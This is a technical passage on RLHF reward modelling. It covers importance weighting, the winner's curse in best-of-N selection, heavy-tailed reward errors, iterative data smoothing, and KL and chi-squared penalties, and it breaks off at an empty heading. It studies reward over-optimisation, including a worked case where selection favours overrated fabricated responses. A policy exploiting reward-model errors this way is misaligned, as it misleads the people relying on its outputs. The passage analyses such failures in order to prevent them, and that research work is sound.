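Suppose the reward model has to score pairs from a target distribution T, and let θ_T be the parameter with the smallest average divergence on T. The unweighted fit is close to optimal when the model is correct, but when the model is wrong it converges to θ_S, and its excess loss on T does not shrink to zero. Weighting each comparison by w, the ratio of the target density to the source density, makes the fit converge to θ_T instead.

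Ge and colleagues prove that there are misspecified cases in which the weighted fit converges to the best parameter for the target and the unweighted fit does not. They also bound the excess loss of the weighted fit over θ_T. For large enough n and with high probability, it is at most

c · Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where H_w is the curvature of the target loss at θ_T. G_w is the source average of w² times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. The square means that a few pairs with large weights can dominate the bound. Ge and colleagues prove a matching lower bound only for specially chosen distributions and model classes, so weighting may not be the best method for wrong models in general.

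For the curved reward, suppose 90% of the comparisons are between u = 0 and u = 1, 10% are between u = 0 and u = 6, and the target contains only the second kind. Weighting the two kinds by 0 and 10 makes the slope converge to −0.50 instead of −0.10. The fit is then exact on the target, but it uses only a tenth of the data and is still wrong at u = 1. If all the comparisons were between u = 0 and u = 1, no weights would help, because the source would contain none of the target's pairs.

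### Density ratios for long responses

The theorem requires an upper bound on w. A language model gives every response a positive probability, so the density ratio is always finite, but it can easily be too large to be useful. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its density ratio is also a product. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the response's ratio is about 14,000. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two responses' ratios, so a comparison of two such responses has a weight of about 190 million.

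For best-of-N selection, the density ratio is exactly N·u^(N−1), where u is now the response's position in the reference policy's ranking. The largest ratio is therefore N, and the largest weight for a pair is N². A common rule of thumb for the effective number of comparisons is n divided by the average squared weight, and that average is [N²/(2N − 1)]² here. With 100,000 comparisons, the effective number is about 1,500 for N = 16. For N = 1,000 it is less than one, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 5.9.

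While a policy is training, its density ratios change with every update, so keeping the reward model matched to the policy would mean refitting it each time. The theorem also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance, but weights computed from the policy depend on the labels through the earlier reward model.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply weighting to a language model's reward in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that no parameter value reproduces people's true reward and interpret over-optimisation as covariate shift under a wrong model. Even with unlimited data, the ordinary fit converges to the best approximation for the first policy's responses, which is generally no longer the best for the current policy after the first update.

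Their method reuses the original comparisons:

1. Fit a reward model to labelled pairs of responses from the first policy, and train the policy against it on 100,000 samples.
2. Compute each pair's weight from the current and first policies' probabilities for both responses, and refit the reward model with these weights.
3. Continue training from the current policy, which also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty.
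4. Repeat from step 2 if desired.

They prove a bound on the excess loss of the weighted fit for a fixed current policy. The bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, and falls roughly as 1/√n for standard parametric families, where n is the number of comparisons. Best-of-16 has a W of 256, so it would need about 65,000 times as many comparisons as a W of 1 to get the same bound.

With the exact weights, the method came close to the best policy in three rounds on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled on the same problem.

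The language-model experiments used Reddit summaries and short chatbot instructions for training. A published reward model with eight billion parameters replaced human raters. In each of about 278,000 pairs, the response it scored higher was always labelled as preferred. Its scores were also used to measure how often the final policies' responses beat a reference response. The baseline was ordinary PPO, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it was the related algorithm GRPO.

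| Task and model | Baseline | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Every other row comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements for summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% in three rounds. Refitting the reward model twice increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

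These gains are weak evidence that the weighting itself helps. Because exact weights vary so much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language experiments. A pair whose exact weight is 100 million times another's then counts only about 2% more. Larger powers preserve more of the difference between weights, but they didn't clearly help. In a separate set of two-round runs, win rates were between 70.0% and 74.4% for powers from 0.001 to 0.03, with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

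Most of the two-round gain also appeared when the reward model was left unchanged. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of the time. Resetting the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-round method reached 68.6%. A third round reached 71.7%, but it reset the reference again. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also improved its results, but not to the level of the full method.

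## Optimising against the fit: how selection enlarges its errors

Weighting the comparisons is a remedy for a reward model of the wrong form, but optimising a policy against a model of the right form can also go wrong. Optimisation favours the responses with the highest fitted reward. Some of them score highly because they are good, and others because the estimate happens to be too high.

### Regret as the sum of two errors

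Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average fitted reward. Let π* be the policy that maximises J, and π̂ the one that maximises Ĵ. The regret of π̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the fit underestimates the value of the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates that of the chosen one. An arbitrary offset f(x) in the fitted reward does not change this bound, since it lowers one of these errors by as much as it raises the other.

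The best policy, π*, doesn't depend on the comparisons, so if the fit is unbiased, its error at π* averages zero over repeated datasets. The error at π̂ does not average zero, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice of policy. For a single prompt, π̂ picks the response with the highest fitted reward, which is at least the fitted reward of the best response. The best response's fitted reward equals its true reward on average, and that true reward is at least the true reward of the response π̂ picks. On average, then, the picked response's fitted reward is at least its true reward. This effect is called the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

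Suppose all responses have the same true reward, and the fitted rewards have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The highest fitted reward then exceeds the true reward by 0.11 on average among two responses, and by 0.65 among 1,000. The regret is still zero because all the responses are equally good, so a large error at the chosen response doesn't always do damage.

### When the damage disappears with more data

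With a correct linear model, the regret goes to zero if the feature vectors are no longer than L and the compared pairs inform us about every direction. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the average of z zᵀ over the compared pairs, and let ε be the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove on the root-mean-square error over those pairs. The length of θ̂ − θ* is then at most ε/√κ. Two feature vectors of length L differ by at most 2L, so with probability at least 1 − δ

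error in any reward difference ≤ 2Lε/√κ

This holds for every prompt and every pair of responses simultaneously. On each prompt, the two errors in the regret bound add up to the error in the reward difference between the best response and the chosen response. The regret is therefore also at most 2Lε/√κ, which shrinks as 1/√n when κ stays fixed.

The bound doesn't depend on how many responses the policy searches through, because the errors in their estimated rewards aren't independent. They all come from the same d estimated weights. The search can still find the response whose features multiply those errors the most. Suppose readers slightly dislike length, with a true weight of −0.02 per hundred words, and the policy can write anything from 100 to 3,100 words. If length differences in the compared pairs have a standard deviation of 100 words, the standard error of the weight is about 2/√n.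 With 1,000 comparisons, the fitted weight has the wrong sign 38% of the time. When that happens, the policy writes 3,100 words and loses 0.6 in true reward compared with writing 100. Its expected regret is therefore 0.23, which falls to 0.10 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.0005 with 100,000.

The argument requires a uniform bound, which limits the error on every response. Guarantees for more flexible reward functions usually limit only the average error. Best-of-N selection can make a response up to N times as probable as under the reference policy, so an average absolute error of 0.01 among reference responses can grow to as much as 0.01 × N among the selected ones.

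### The best of a thousand responses

Suppose a response has true reward V and fitted reward U = V + X, where V and the error X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This fit would look reasonable on held-out data, since it ranks 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

The highest of 1,000 independent standard normal values is 3.24 on average. The fitted reward has variance 2, so the selected response's expected fitted reward is √2 × 3.24 = 4.58. True reward and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of the selected response's fitted reward. Its expected true reward is therefore 2.29.

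| Responses searched | Fitted reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

At 1,000 responses the regret is 3.24 − 2.29 = 0.95. The fit overrates the winner by 2.29 and is right on average about the truly best response. The middle bracket subtracts 4.58 − 3.24 = 1.34, so the total is 2.29 − 1.34 = 0.95.

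As the search grows, the gap between fitted and true reward widens, but the true reward keeps rising. With normal errors of variance v, the expected true reward of a response is its fitted reward divided by 1 + v. A large v makes selection inefficient, but no value of v makes it harmful.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what any method could gain from n comparisons in a similar setting. True rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and a share q of all responses suits a given prompt. The expected gain over the average response is at most

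s √(2 log(1 + 2qn))

This is because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the data contain no information about the others. With s = 1 and q = 1%, the limit is 3.90 for 100,000 comparisons and 4.45 for a million. Aouad and colleagues also prove that comparing every pair within a small set of responses can achieve a gain of this order. The slow growth depends on assuming that rewards are independent, which they are not when responses share features.

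### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are harmless in this sense because very large ones are extremely rare. A variable has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed errors affect selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

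They considered responses whose fitted reward exceeds a threshold t. If the error X is independent of the true reward V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of these responses approaches that of an unselected response as t grows. If X has a light enough tail, such as a normal one, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without bound. Their main results are about the KL penalty, which can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

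For an example, keep V standard normal and let X follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3.

| Fitted reward | Expected true reward, normal errors with variance 3 | Expected true reward, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With t-distributed errors, the expected true reward rises and then falls back towards zero, the average for all responses, as selection gets stronger. This happens even though the errors are independent of quality and average zero. A fitted reward of 10 could come from a true reward of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true reward near 0 and an error of about 10. The second is much more likely, because a true reward of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than one near 0, while an error of 5 is only about 14 times as common as an error of 10. About one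 response in 900 scores above 10, so a search of a few thousand will usually find one.

It isn't clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked approximately normal. Results for strings of random tokens were more ambiguous, and a direct search for high-scoring strings achieved only small gains. Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed. However, a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in a million responses. A reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so its scores can't strictly have a heavy tail, but they can behave as if they had one over the range that an optimiser explores.

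### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with dependent errors. The true reward V is standard normal, and the error has mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 otherwise. The fit is unbiased at every level of quality, but a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because a true reward of that size is far rarer. They state that the average true reward of the selected responses tends to 0 as the selection threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because among the mediocre responses those with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since the average true reward stays bounded while the fitted reward grows without limit.

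True reward can fall well below its starting point if the errors are concentrated among bad responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a convincing fabrication, with a true reward of −3 and a fitted reward of 6. The fit is exact for all other responses, whose rewards are standard normal.

| Responses searched | Chance of finding a fabrication | Fitted reward of the winner | True reward of the winner |
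|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.58 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.84 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 6.0 | −3.0 |

The fit's average absolute error over reference responses is 0.009. At N = 100, it overrates the winner by 0.86 on average, close to the maximum of 0.9, which is N times the average error. A developer who stopped at 100 responses would find the true reward about as good as predicted in nine cases out of ten, and would have little warning of what happens at 1,000.

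Kwa and colleagues use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in experiments. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear to have light tails, so independent errors should never cause such a fall. They suspect that the responses with the largest errors have features that people dislike, and say more research is needed to understand why. On the theoretical side, Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marklund and co-authors in which selecting from a large space of outcomes leads to catastrophic performance with high probability.

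### A decisive pair that people compare once

The examples so far assumed a distribution of errors. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which maximum likelihood itself produces the harmful error, even though the model is correct and linear. The case has one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response, and its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero.

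| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ |

People compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons. These responses differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons give a very precise estimate of θ₂ but no information about θ₁. The remaining comparison is between a₂ and a₃, which differ only in the first feature, so all the evidence about θ₁ comes from this one judgement, however large n is.

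The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, the likelihood increases with θ₁, so the fitted θ̂₁ is positive. A positive θ̂₁ ranks a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, whatever the value of θ̂₂. The greedy policy therefore picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof multiplies three numbers: 0.26 for the unlucky judgement, 0.5 for the chance that θ̂₂ is not too high, and the loss of 1. They need the second factor because they restrict the weights to a bounded set, in which a very high θ̂₂ could force θ̂₁ below zero. Their printed argument for this factor assumes n above 500. But such high values of θ̂₂ are rare even for small n, and a direct calculation gives an expected regret above 0.25 for every n, approaching 0.27 as n grows. On the same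 example, a cautious estimate that lowers uncertain scores has a regret of order 1/√n.

This does not contradict the consistency theorem, which keeps the distribution of pairs fixed as n grows, so people eventually compare every pair in the distribution as often as we like. Here the share of comparisons that involve a₃ is 1/n, so the distribution changes with n. The Fisher information about θ₁ in the whole dataset is 0.2 for every n. If a fixed 1% of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, there would be 100 of them at n = 10,000, and the chance that a₂ won most of them would be about one in four million.

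After the unlucky judgement, the bounded set limits θ̂₁ to about 1.4, which is 2.4 too high. At n = 10,000, this adds only 0.024 to the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. The uniform bound from the good case, 2Lε/√κ, correctly does not shrink as n grows, because the smallest relevant eigenvalue κ is 1/n and dividing by √κ cancels the 1/√n in ε.

### Three responses with free scores

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) simplifies the example further by dropping the features and giving each response its own unbounded score. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once.

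The two responses are compared only once and their scores are unconstrained, so maximum likelihood gives the winner an infinite lead. There is a 27% chance that the third response wins, in which case the greedy policy picks it and loses 1. Whichever response wins, the fitted model has an infinite expected loss, because it predicts a 100% chance of winning where the true chance is 73% or 27%. The paper traces both overfitting and over-optimisation to such cases.

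If the pairs are drawn at random and the rare pair has a probability of 1/n, people compare that pair exactly once about 37% of the time. The chance that they compare it only once and the third response wins is therefore about 10%. This is consistent with the theorem in the same paper that a regret of 1 has a probability of at least 9%.

The 10% risk can grow in real datasets, which contain many rarely compared kinds of response. If ten poor alternatives were each compared once with the best response, and each had the same 27% chance of winning, there would be a 96% chance that at least one won. The example is intended as a small-scale version of high-dimensional data, where the number of comparisons is similar to the number of features and some features hardly vary.

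Stopping training early helps. If all scores start equal, then after one gradient step a response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A response that people compared only once can't get far ahead, which may explain why developers have had success training reward models for only one or two passes. But stopping early can also favour a response because it was compared more often. A response that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has a net total of 200, and would rank above one that won all 100 of its comparisons.

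### Iterative data smoothing

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose in the 2024 paper changes the labels during training. Each comparison starts with its recorded label, 1 or 0. Every round then has two steps:

1. Move the reward parameters one gradient step of size α down the cross-entropy loss, using the current labels.
2. Move each label a fraction β of the way towards the probability that the updated model gives to that outcome.

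Training stops when the rewards settle. For a frequently compared pair, the gradient is large, so the reward difference fits the observed share of wins before the labels have changed much. For a rarely compared pair, the label changes first. The model starts out predicting 50%, so the label moves towards one half, and the gradient pushing the two rewards apart soon becomes small.

The formal analysis uses a differential equation for a single pair. Its only equilibrium is a reward difference of zero with labels of one half, so the estimate is useful only for a limited time, after the rewards have adjusted and before the labels have decayed. The equation differs slightly from the algorithm because it assumes that when the label of a won comparison has moved to y, the label of a lost one has moved to 1 − y. In the algorithm, both labels approach the same model probability.

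For a linear reward that starts at θ = 0, one can work out where the algorithm itself ends. With small steps, every change in θ is proportional to the label changes in the same round. Adding them up until each label equals the model's probability gives

(β/α) θ = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − σ(θ·zᵢ)) zᵢ

where cᵢ is the original label. This is the condition for maximising the average log-likelihood minus (β/2α) times the squared length of θ. So for a linear reward, the method is equivalent to maximum likelihood with an ordinary penalty on large weights. In the three-response example with α/β = 10 and the unlucky result, the scores settle at about 0.40, −0.40 and 0.01, and the greedy policy makes the right choice. The cost is some shrinkage, since the first two responses differ by 0.80 instead of 1. A rarely compared response stays near the starting score of zero even if it is excellent.

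The experiments began with 10 and 20 free scores and only 60 comparisons. The test loss of plain maximum likelihood rose during training, while the loss under smoothing fell and then levelled off. Policies optimised against the smoothed rewards reached the best response, while those optimised against the plain fit got worse. A pessimistic version of maximum likelihood also got worse, perhaps because the scores had no bound. These curves come from a single random seed, and the authors note that the results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

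They then trained reward models of 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters on prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A six-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, whereas the smoothed loss kept falling. For each method, they took the reward model with the lowest validation loss and optimised a policy against it with PPO. The true reward fell after a few thousand steps under the ordinary model but kept growing under the smoothed one.

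The six-billion-parameter model generated its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the experiment mostly tests whether smoothing reduces the effect of noisy labels. Human labels could also contain systematic errors, and moving the labels towards the model's own predictions would not remove those errors. The paper acknowledges that bias, as well as variance, may contribute to over-optimisation.

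## Guarantees for policies held close to a reference policy

Developers usually optimise a policy for the fitted reward with a KL penalty that keeps it near the reference policy. The compared responses often come from the reference policy or similar ones, so the reward model's accuracy on them is some evidence of its accuracy on the new policy's responses. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the penalty lets the response probabilities change.

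### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The optimum under a KL penalty, as before, is

π_τ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over the reference policy's responses. To prove it, solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = τ log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting that into the penalised objective J_τ(π), the expected reward minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), gives

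J_τ(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_τ)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π_τ. So π_τ is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly τ KL(π ‖ π_τ).

The density ratio π_τ(y)/π_ref(y) is exp(r(y)/τ)/Z. If the rewards for the prompt span R units, the ratio lies between e^(−R/τ) and e^(R/τ), because Z is an average of the values that exp(r(y)/τ) takes. With rewards spanning 10 units, the upper limit is about 22,000 at τ = 1, 148 at τ = 2, and 7.4 at τ = 5. The penalty therefore guarantees some coverage, but the limit grows exponentially in 1/τ. At τ = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million that scores 10 above all the others ends up with a probability of about 2%, whether that score is correct or a fitting error.

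### Carrying the error over to a new policy

Let e(x, y) be the fitted reward's error on response y to prompt x, minus its average error over the reference policy's responses to x. Subtracting the average removes the offset f(x) that comparisons can't determine. Let L be the mean of e² under the reference policy. L is half the mean squared error in the reward difference between two independent reference responses, which is the kind of error that maximum likelihood theory bounds.

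Write w for the density ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). An average under π is the same as a weighted average under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

|E_π[e]| = |E_ref[w e]| ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √L

The average of w² under the reference policy equals the average of w under π. This quantity, the coverage coefficient C_π, is 1 if π = π_ref and larger otherwise, and C_π − 1 is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between the two policies. So the fit's error in estimating the improvement of π over the reference policy is at most √(C_π L). A similar step bounds the mean squared error under π by L times the largest value of w.

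Tang, Chen and He (2026) use this argument in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and split the coefficient into one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. Both factors apply when a developer deploys the policy on new kinds of prompt.

For the KL-penalised optimum, C_π is at most e^(R/τ). If the rewards span R = 10 units and the root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.1, the bound on the new policy's average error is 0.27 at τ = 5 and 1.2 at τ = 2. At τ = 1 the bound is 15, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of the rewards.

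For best-of-N selection, C_π is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 was a fabrication overrated by 9, the root-mean-square error is 0.28. At N = 100, the bound is 2.0 and the actual overestimate is 0.9. At N = 1,000, the bound is 6.4 and the actual overestimate is 5.7, so the inequality can be nearly tight.

The guarantee also holds for every policy at once, including one that optimisation selected because of the errors in r̂. The theory for a fixed target distribution does not cover such a policy. The guarantee does not require a correct model either, because L can include errors that more comparisons wouldn't remove.

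### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

The regret is at most the error at the best policy π* plus the error at the chosen policy π̂. With the bound above,

regret ≤ √(C_π* L) + √(C_π̂ L)

Because π̂ isn't known in advance, a guarantee for a method that simply maximises the fitted reward requires C_π to be small for every policy the method might choose. This condition is called all-policy coverage. Single-policy coverage requires a small C_π only for one good policy, the one the guarantee compares against.

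The two requirements differ greatly for language models. A policy that always gives a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy has a C_π of a million, so all-policy coverage fails if the policy class contains such a policy. But a policy that draws 16 responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest true reward has a C_π of only 8.3.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this distinction to ask whether over-optimisation comes from missing information or from the algorithm. If every method needed all-policy coverage, the comparisons would contain too little information, but if some method succeeds with single-policy coverage, the usual algorithms fail to use information that the comparisons contain. Unpenalised maximisation needs all-policy coverage, and it fails in Zhu and colleagues'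 example, where people compare a decisive pair only once.

### Maximum likelihood with a KL penalty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the maximum likelihood estimate can be good enough when the policy is optimised with a KL penalty. "Greedy sampling" here means using the estimate without allowing for its uncertainty. The resulting policy is the KL-penalised optimum for r̂, so it spreads its probability over many responses, unlike the greedy policy discussed earlier.

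The guarantees assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, and that the true reward belongs to a finite set of M candidates. The proof for a fixed dataset has four steps.

1. The policy's shortfall in penalised reward is at most 1/τ times the mean squared error of r̂. This mean is taken under a policy that is optimal for some reward between r̂ and the true one.
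2. That policy's density ratio is at most e^(1/τ), so the squared error under it is at most a constant multiple of the squared error under the reference policy.
3. A coefficient C measures how well the compared pairs cover pairs of reference responses, and moves the error from the reference policy to the data.
4. On the data, the squared error of maximum likelihood falls as log(M/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is therefore at most ε once

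n ≥ (6/τ) · e^(2/τ + 1) · C · log(M/δ) / ε

The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε, whereas unpenalised problems generally need 1/ε². The difference comes from Step 1. Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, τ = 1, and the fitted reward is 0.2 higher for one of them. The policy then chooses that response 55% of the time, and its penalised shortfall is 0.005. If the error were 0.02, the shortfall would be 0.00005, because it scales with the square of the error. A greedy policy always chooses the response with the higher fitted reward, so a wrong choice can lose as much as the error itself.

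Wu and colleagues also analyse an online version, which collects one new comparison per round between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then refits. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. Earlier methods with the same rates added a bonus or a deduction for uncertainty, which is hard to compute for large models. Wu and colleagues tested their method in simulations, not on a language model, with six possible responses, five-dimensional features and τ = 1. Plain maximum likelihood did about as well as methods with a bonus, although its total shortfall was slightly higher.

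#### Why the decisive pair does less harm

The decisive pair appears in only one of n comparisons. If the reference policy often produces both responses in the pair, the coefficient C grows with n, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. If the reference policy produces the rare response with probability 1/n, C can stay small. The penalised policy then gives that response a probability of at most e^(1/τ)/n, even if the fitted reward model wrongly ranks it first. At τ = 1 and n = 1,000, this limit is about 0.3%. At τ = 0.1 it exceeds 100%, so the penalty no longer guarantees that the response stays rare.

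Wu and colleagues define C using the empirical frequencies of responses in the dataset, so C is infinite if even one possible response never appears there. Their proof instead uses the distribution that generated the responses. With that distribution, C equals 1 if both responses in every pair come from the reference policy.

#### The size of the constants

Take C = 1, log(M/δ) = 10 (about 1,100 candidate rewards at 95% confidence) and ε = 0.01.

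| τ | Limit on the density ratio | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 120,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.8 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 79 trillion |

InstructGPT had at most 1.2 million comparisons, so it could meet only the requirement in the first row, where τ = 1. At that τ, the policy hardly moves from the reference policy, which is itself never more than 0.125 below the optimum in penalised reward. Guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 would therefore be almost worthless.

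A small penalised shortfall also doesn't imply a high true reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At τ = 1, the penalised optimum gives the good response a probability of 0.27%. This policy has no regret by Wu and colleagues' measure, but its average true reward is 0.003 and the maximum possible is 1. At τ = 0.1, the optimum gives the good response a probability of 96%, but the guarantee then requires the 79 trillion comparisons in the last row.

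In general, the penalised optimum's true reward is at most τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) below that of a policy π*. Lowering τ reduces this bound in proportion but raises the coverage factor exponentially.

Wu and colleagues also prove the 1/ε rate for arbitrary preference probabilities, including those that form cycles. The goal is then an equilibrium in which two policies compete for the judge's preference, and the true preference function must still be among the candidates. The constants are much worse, and with the same settings and τ = 1, the theorem requires 95 million comparisons.

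### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues measure regret in true reward with no penalty subtracted, and they change the penalty instead of the fit. In the version with a separate reward model, the reward still comes from maximum likelihood, but the policy maximises

E_π[r̂] − λ C_π

where λ is the weight of the new penalty. The bound on the error at π̂ was √(C_π̂ L), which involves the same coefficient, and this is why the method works. For any positive λ,

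√(C_π̂ L) ≤ λ C_π̂ + L/(4λ)

So the true reward of π̂ is at least its penalised fitted reward minus L/(4λ), with all rewards measured relative to the reference policy. Since π̂ maximises the penalised fitted reward, replacing it by π* there can only lower the value. Applying the change of measure once more, at π*, gives

regret ≤ √(C_π* L) + λ C_π* + L/(4λ)

The first term is the fitted reward's error at the good policy. The second is the error the penalty introduces, and the third is the remaining error from over-optimisation. C_π̂ no longer appears, so single-policy coverage is enough. The best λ makes the total 2√(C_π* L), but choosing it requires knowing C_π*.

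Their theorem puts L at order R²e^(4R) log(M/δ)/n, where R is the range of the rewards, and adds two terms for the finite number of prompts and for imperfect optimisation. It also uses a smoothed penalty, because policies with huge density ratios would otherwise make the penalty hard to estimate from a finite set of prompts.

#### χPO

The main algorithm in the paper, χPO, does not use a separate reward model. DPO treats τ log w as the reward of a response. χPO uses λ(w + log w) instead, limits each reward difference to between −2R and 2R, and otherwise maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood. This choice of reward corresponds to an equally weighted mixture of χ² and KL penalties. The KL penalty is included because a χ² penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the probability then no longer determines the reward.

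Under the mixed penalty, the optimal policy satisfies w + log w = (r − a constant)/λ on each prompt, where w is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. At least one response has w ≤ 1, so if the rewards span a range R, no response can have w above 1 + R/λ. With R = 10 and λ = 1, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty alone.

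#### Where the KL penalty is too weak

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁, and 0 for a₂ and a₃. The only other candidate reward swaps the values of a₁ and a₂.

In roughly one dataset in seven, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears. The two candidates then have the same likelihood, and the fit may be the wrong one, which ranks a₂ first. No method could find a₁ from such data, but a good method should still match the policy that always gives a₀. The optima in this case are easy to compute for n = 1,000.

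| Weight of the penalty | Probability of a₂, KL | Regret against a₀, KL | Probability of a₂, mixed | Regret against a₀, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

With a KL penalty of 0.05, the probability of a₀ falls from 50% to 4%, even though a₀ is the best response in the data. Huang and colleagues link this to reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training pairs.

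The KL penalty can still do well in this example at some weights. Its regret is only 0.03 at a weight of about 0.145, and at 0.2 it does better than the mixed penalty. To show that no single weight τ always works, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a₀ is only slightly better than the other responses, so a heavy penalty loses most of the available gain. No τ then suits both prompts. With constant probability, the regret of the KL methods is at least of order 1/log n, while χPO achieves 1/√n. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

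The construction depends on unfavourable choices. The reward class has only two members, the fit breaks a tie the wrong way, and the reference policy changes with n. The construction proves that no general guarantee of the better kind exists for the KL penalty, but it does not show that typical preference data behave like this.

#### Experiments with χPO

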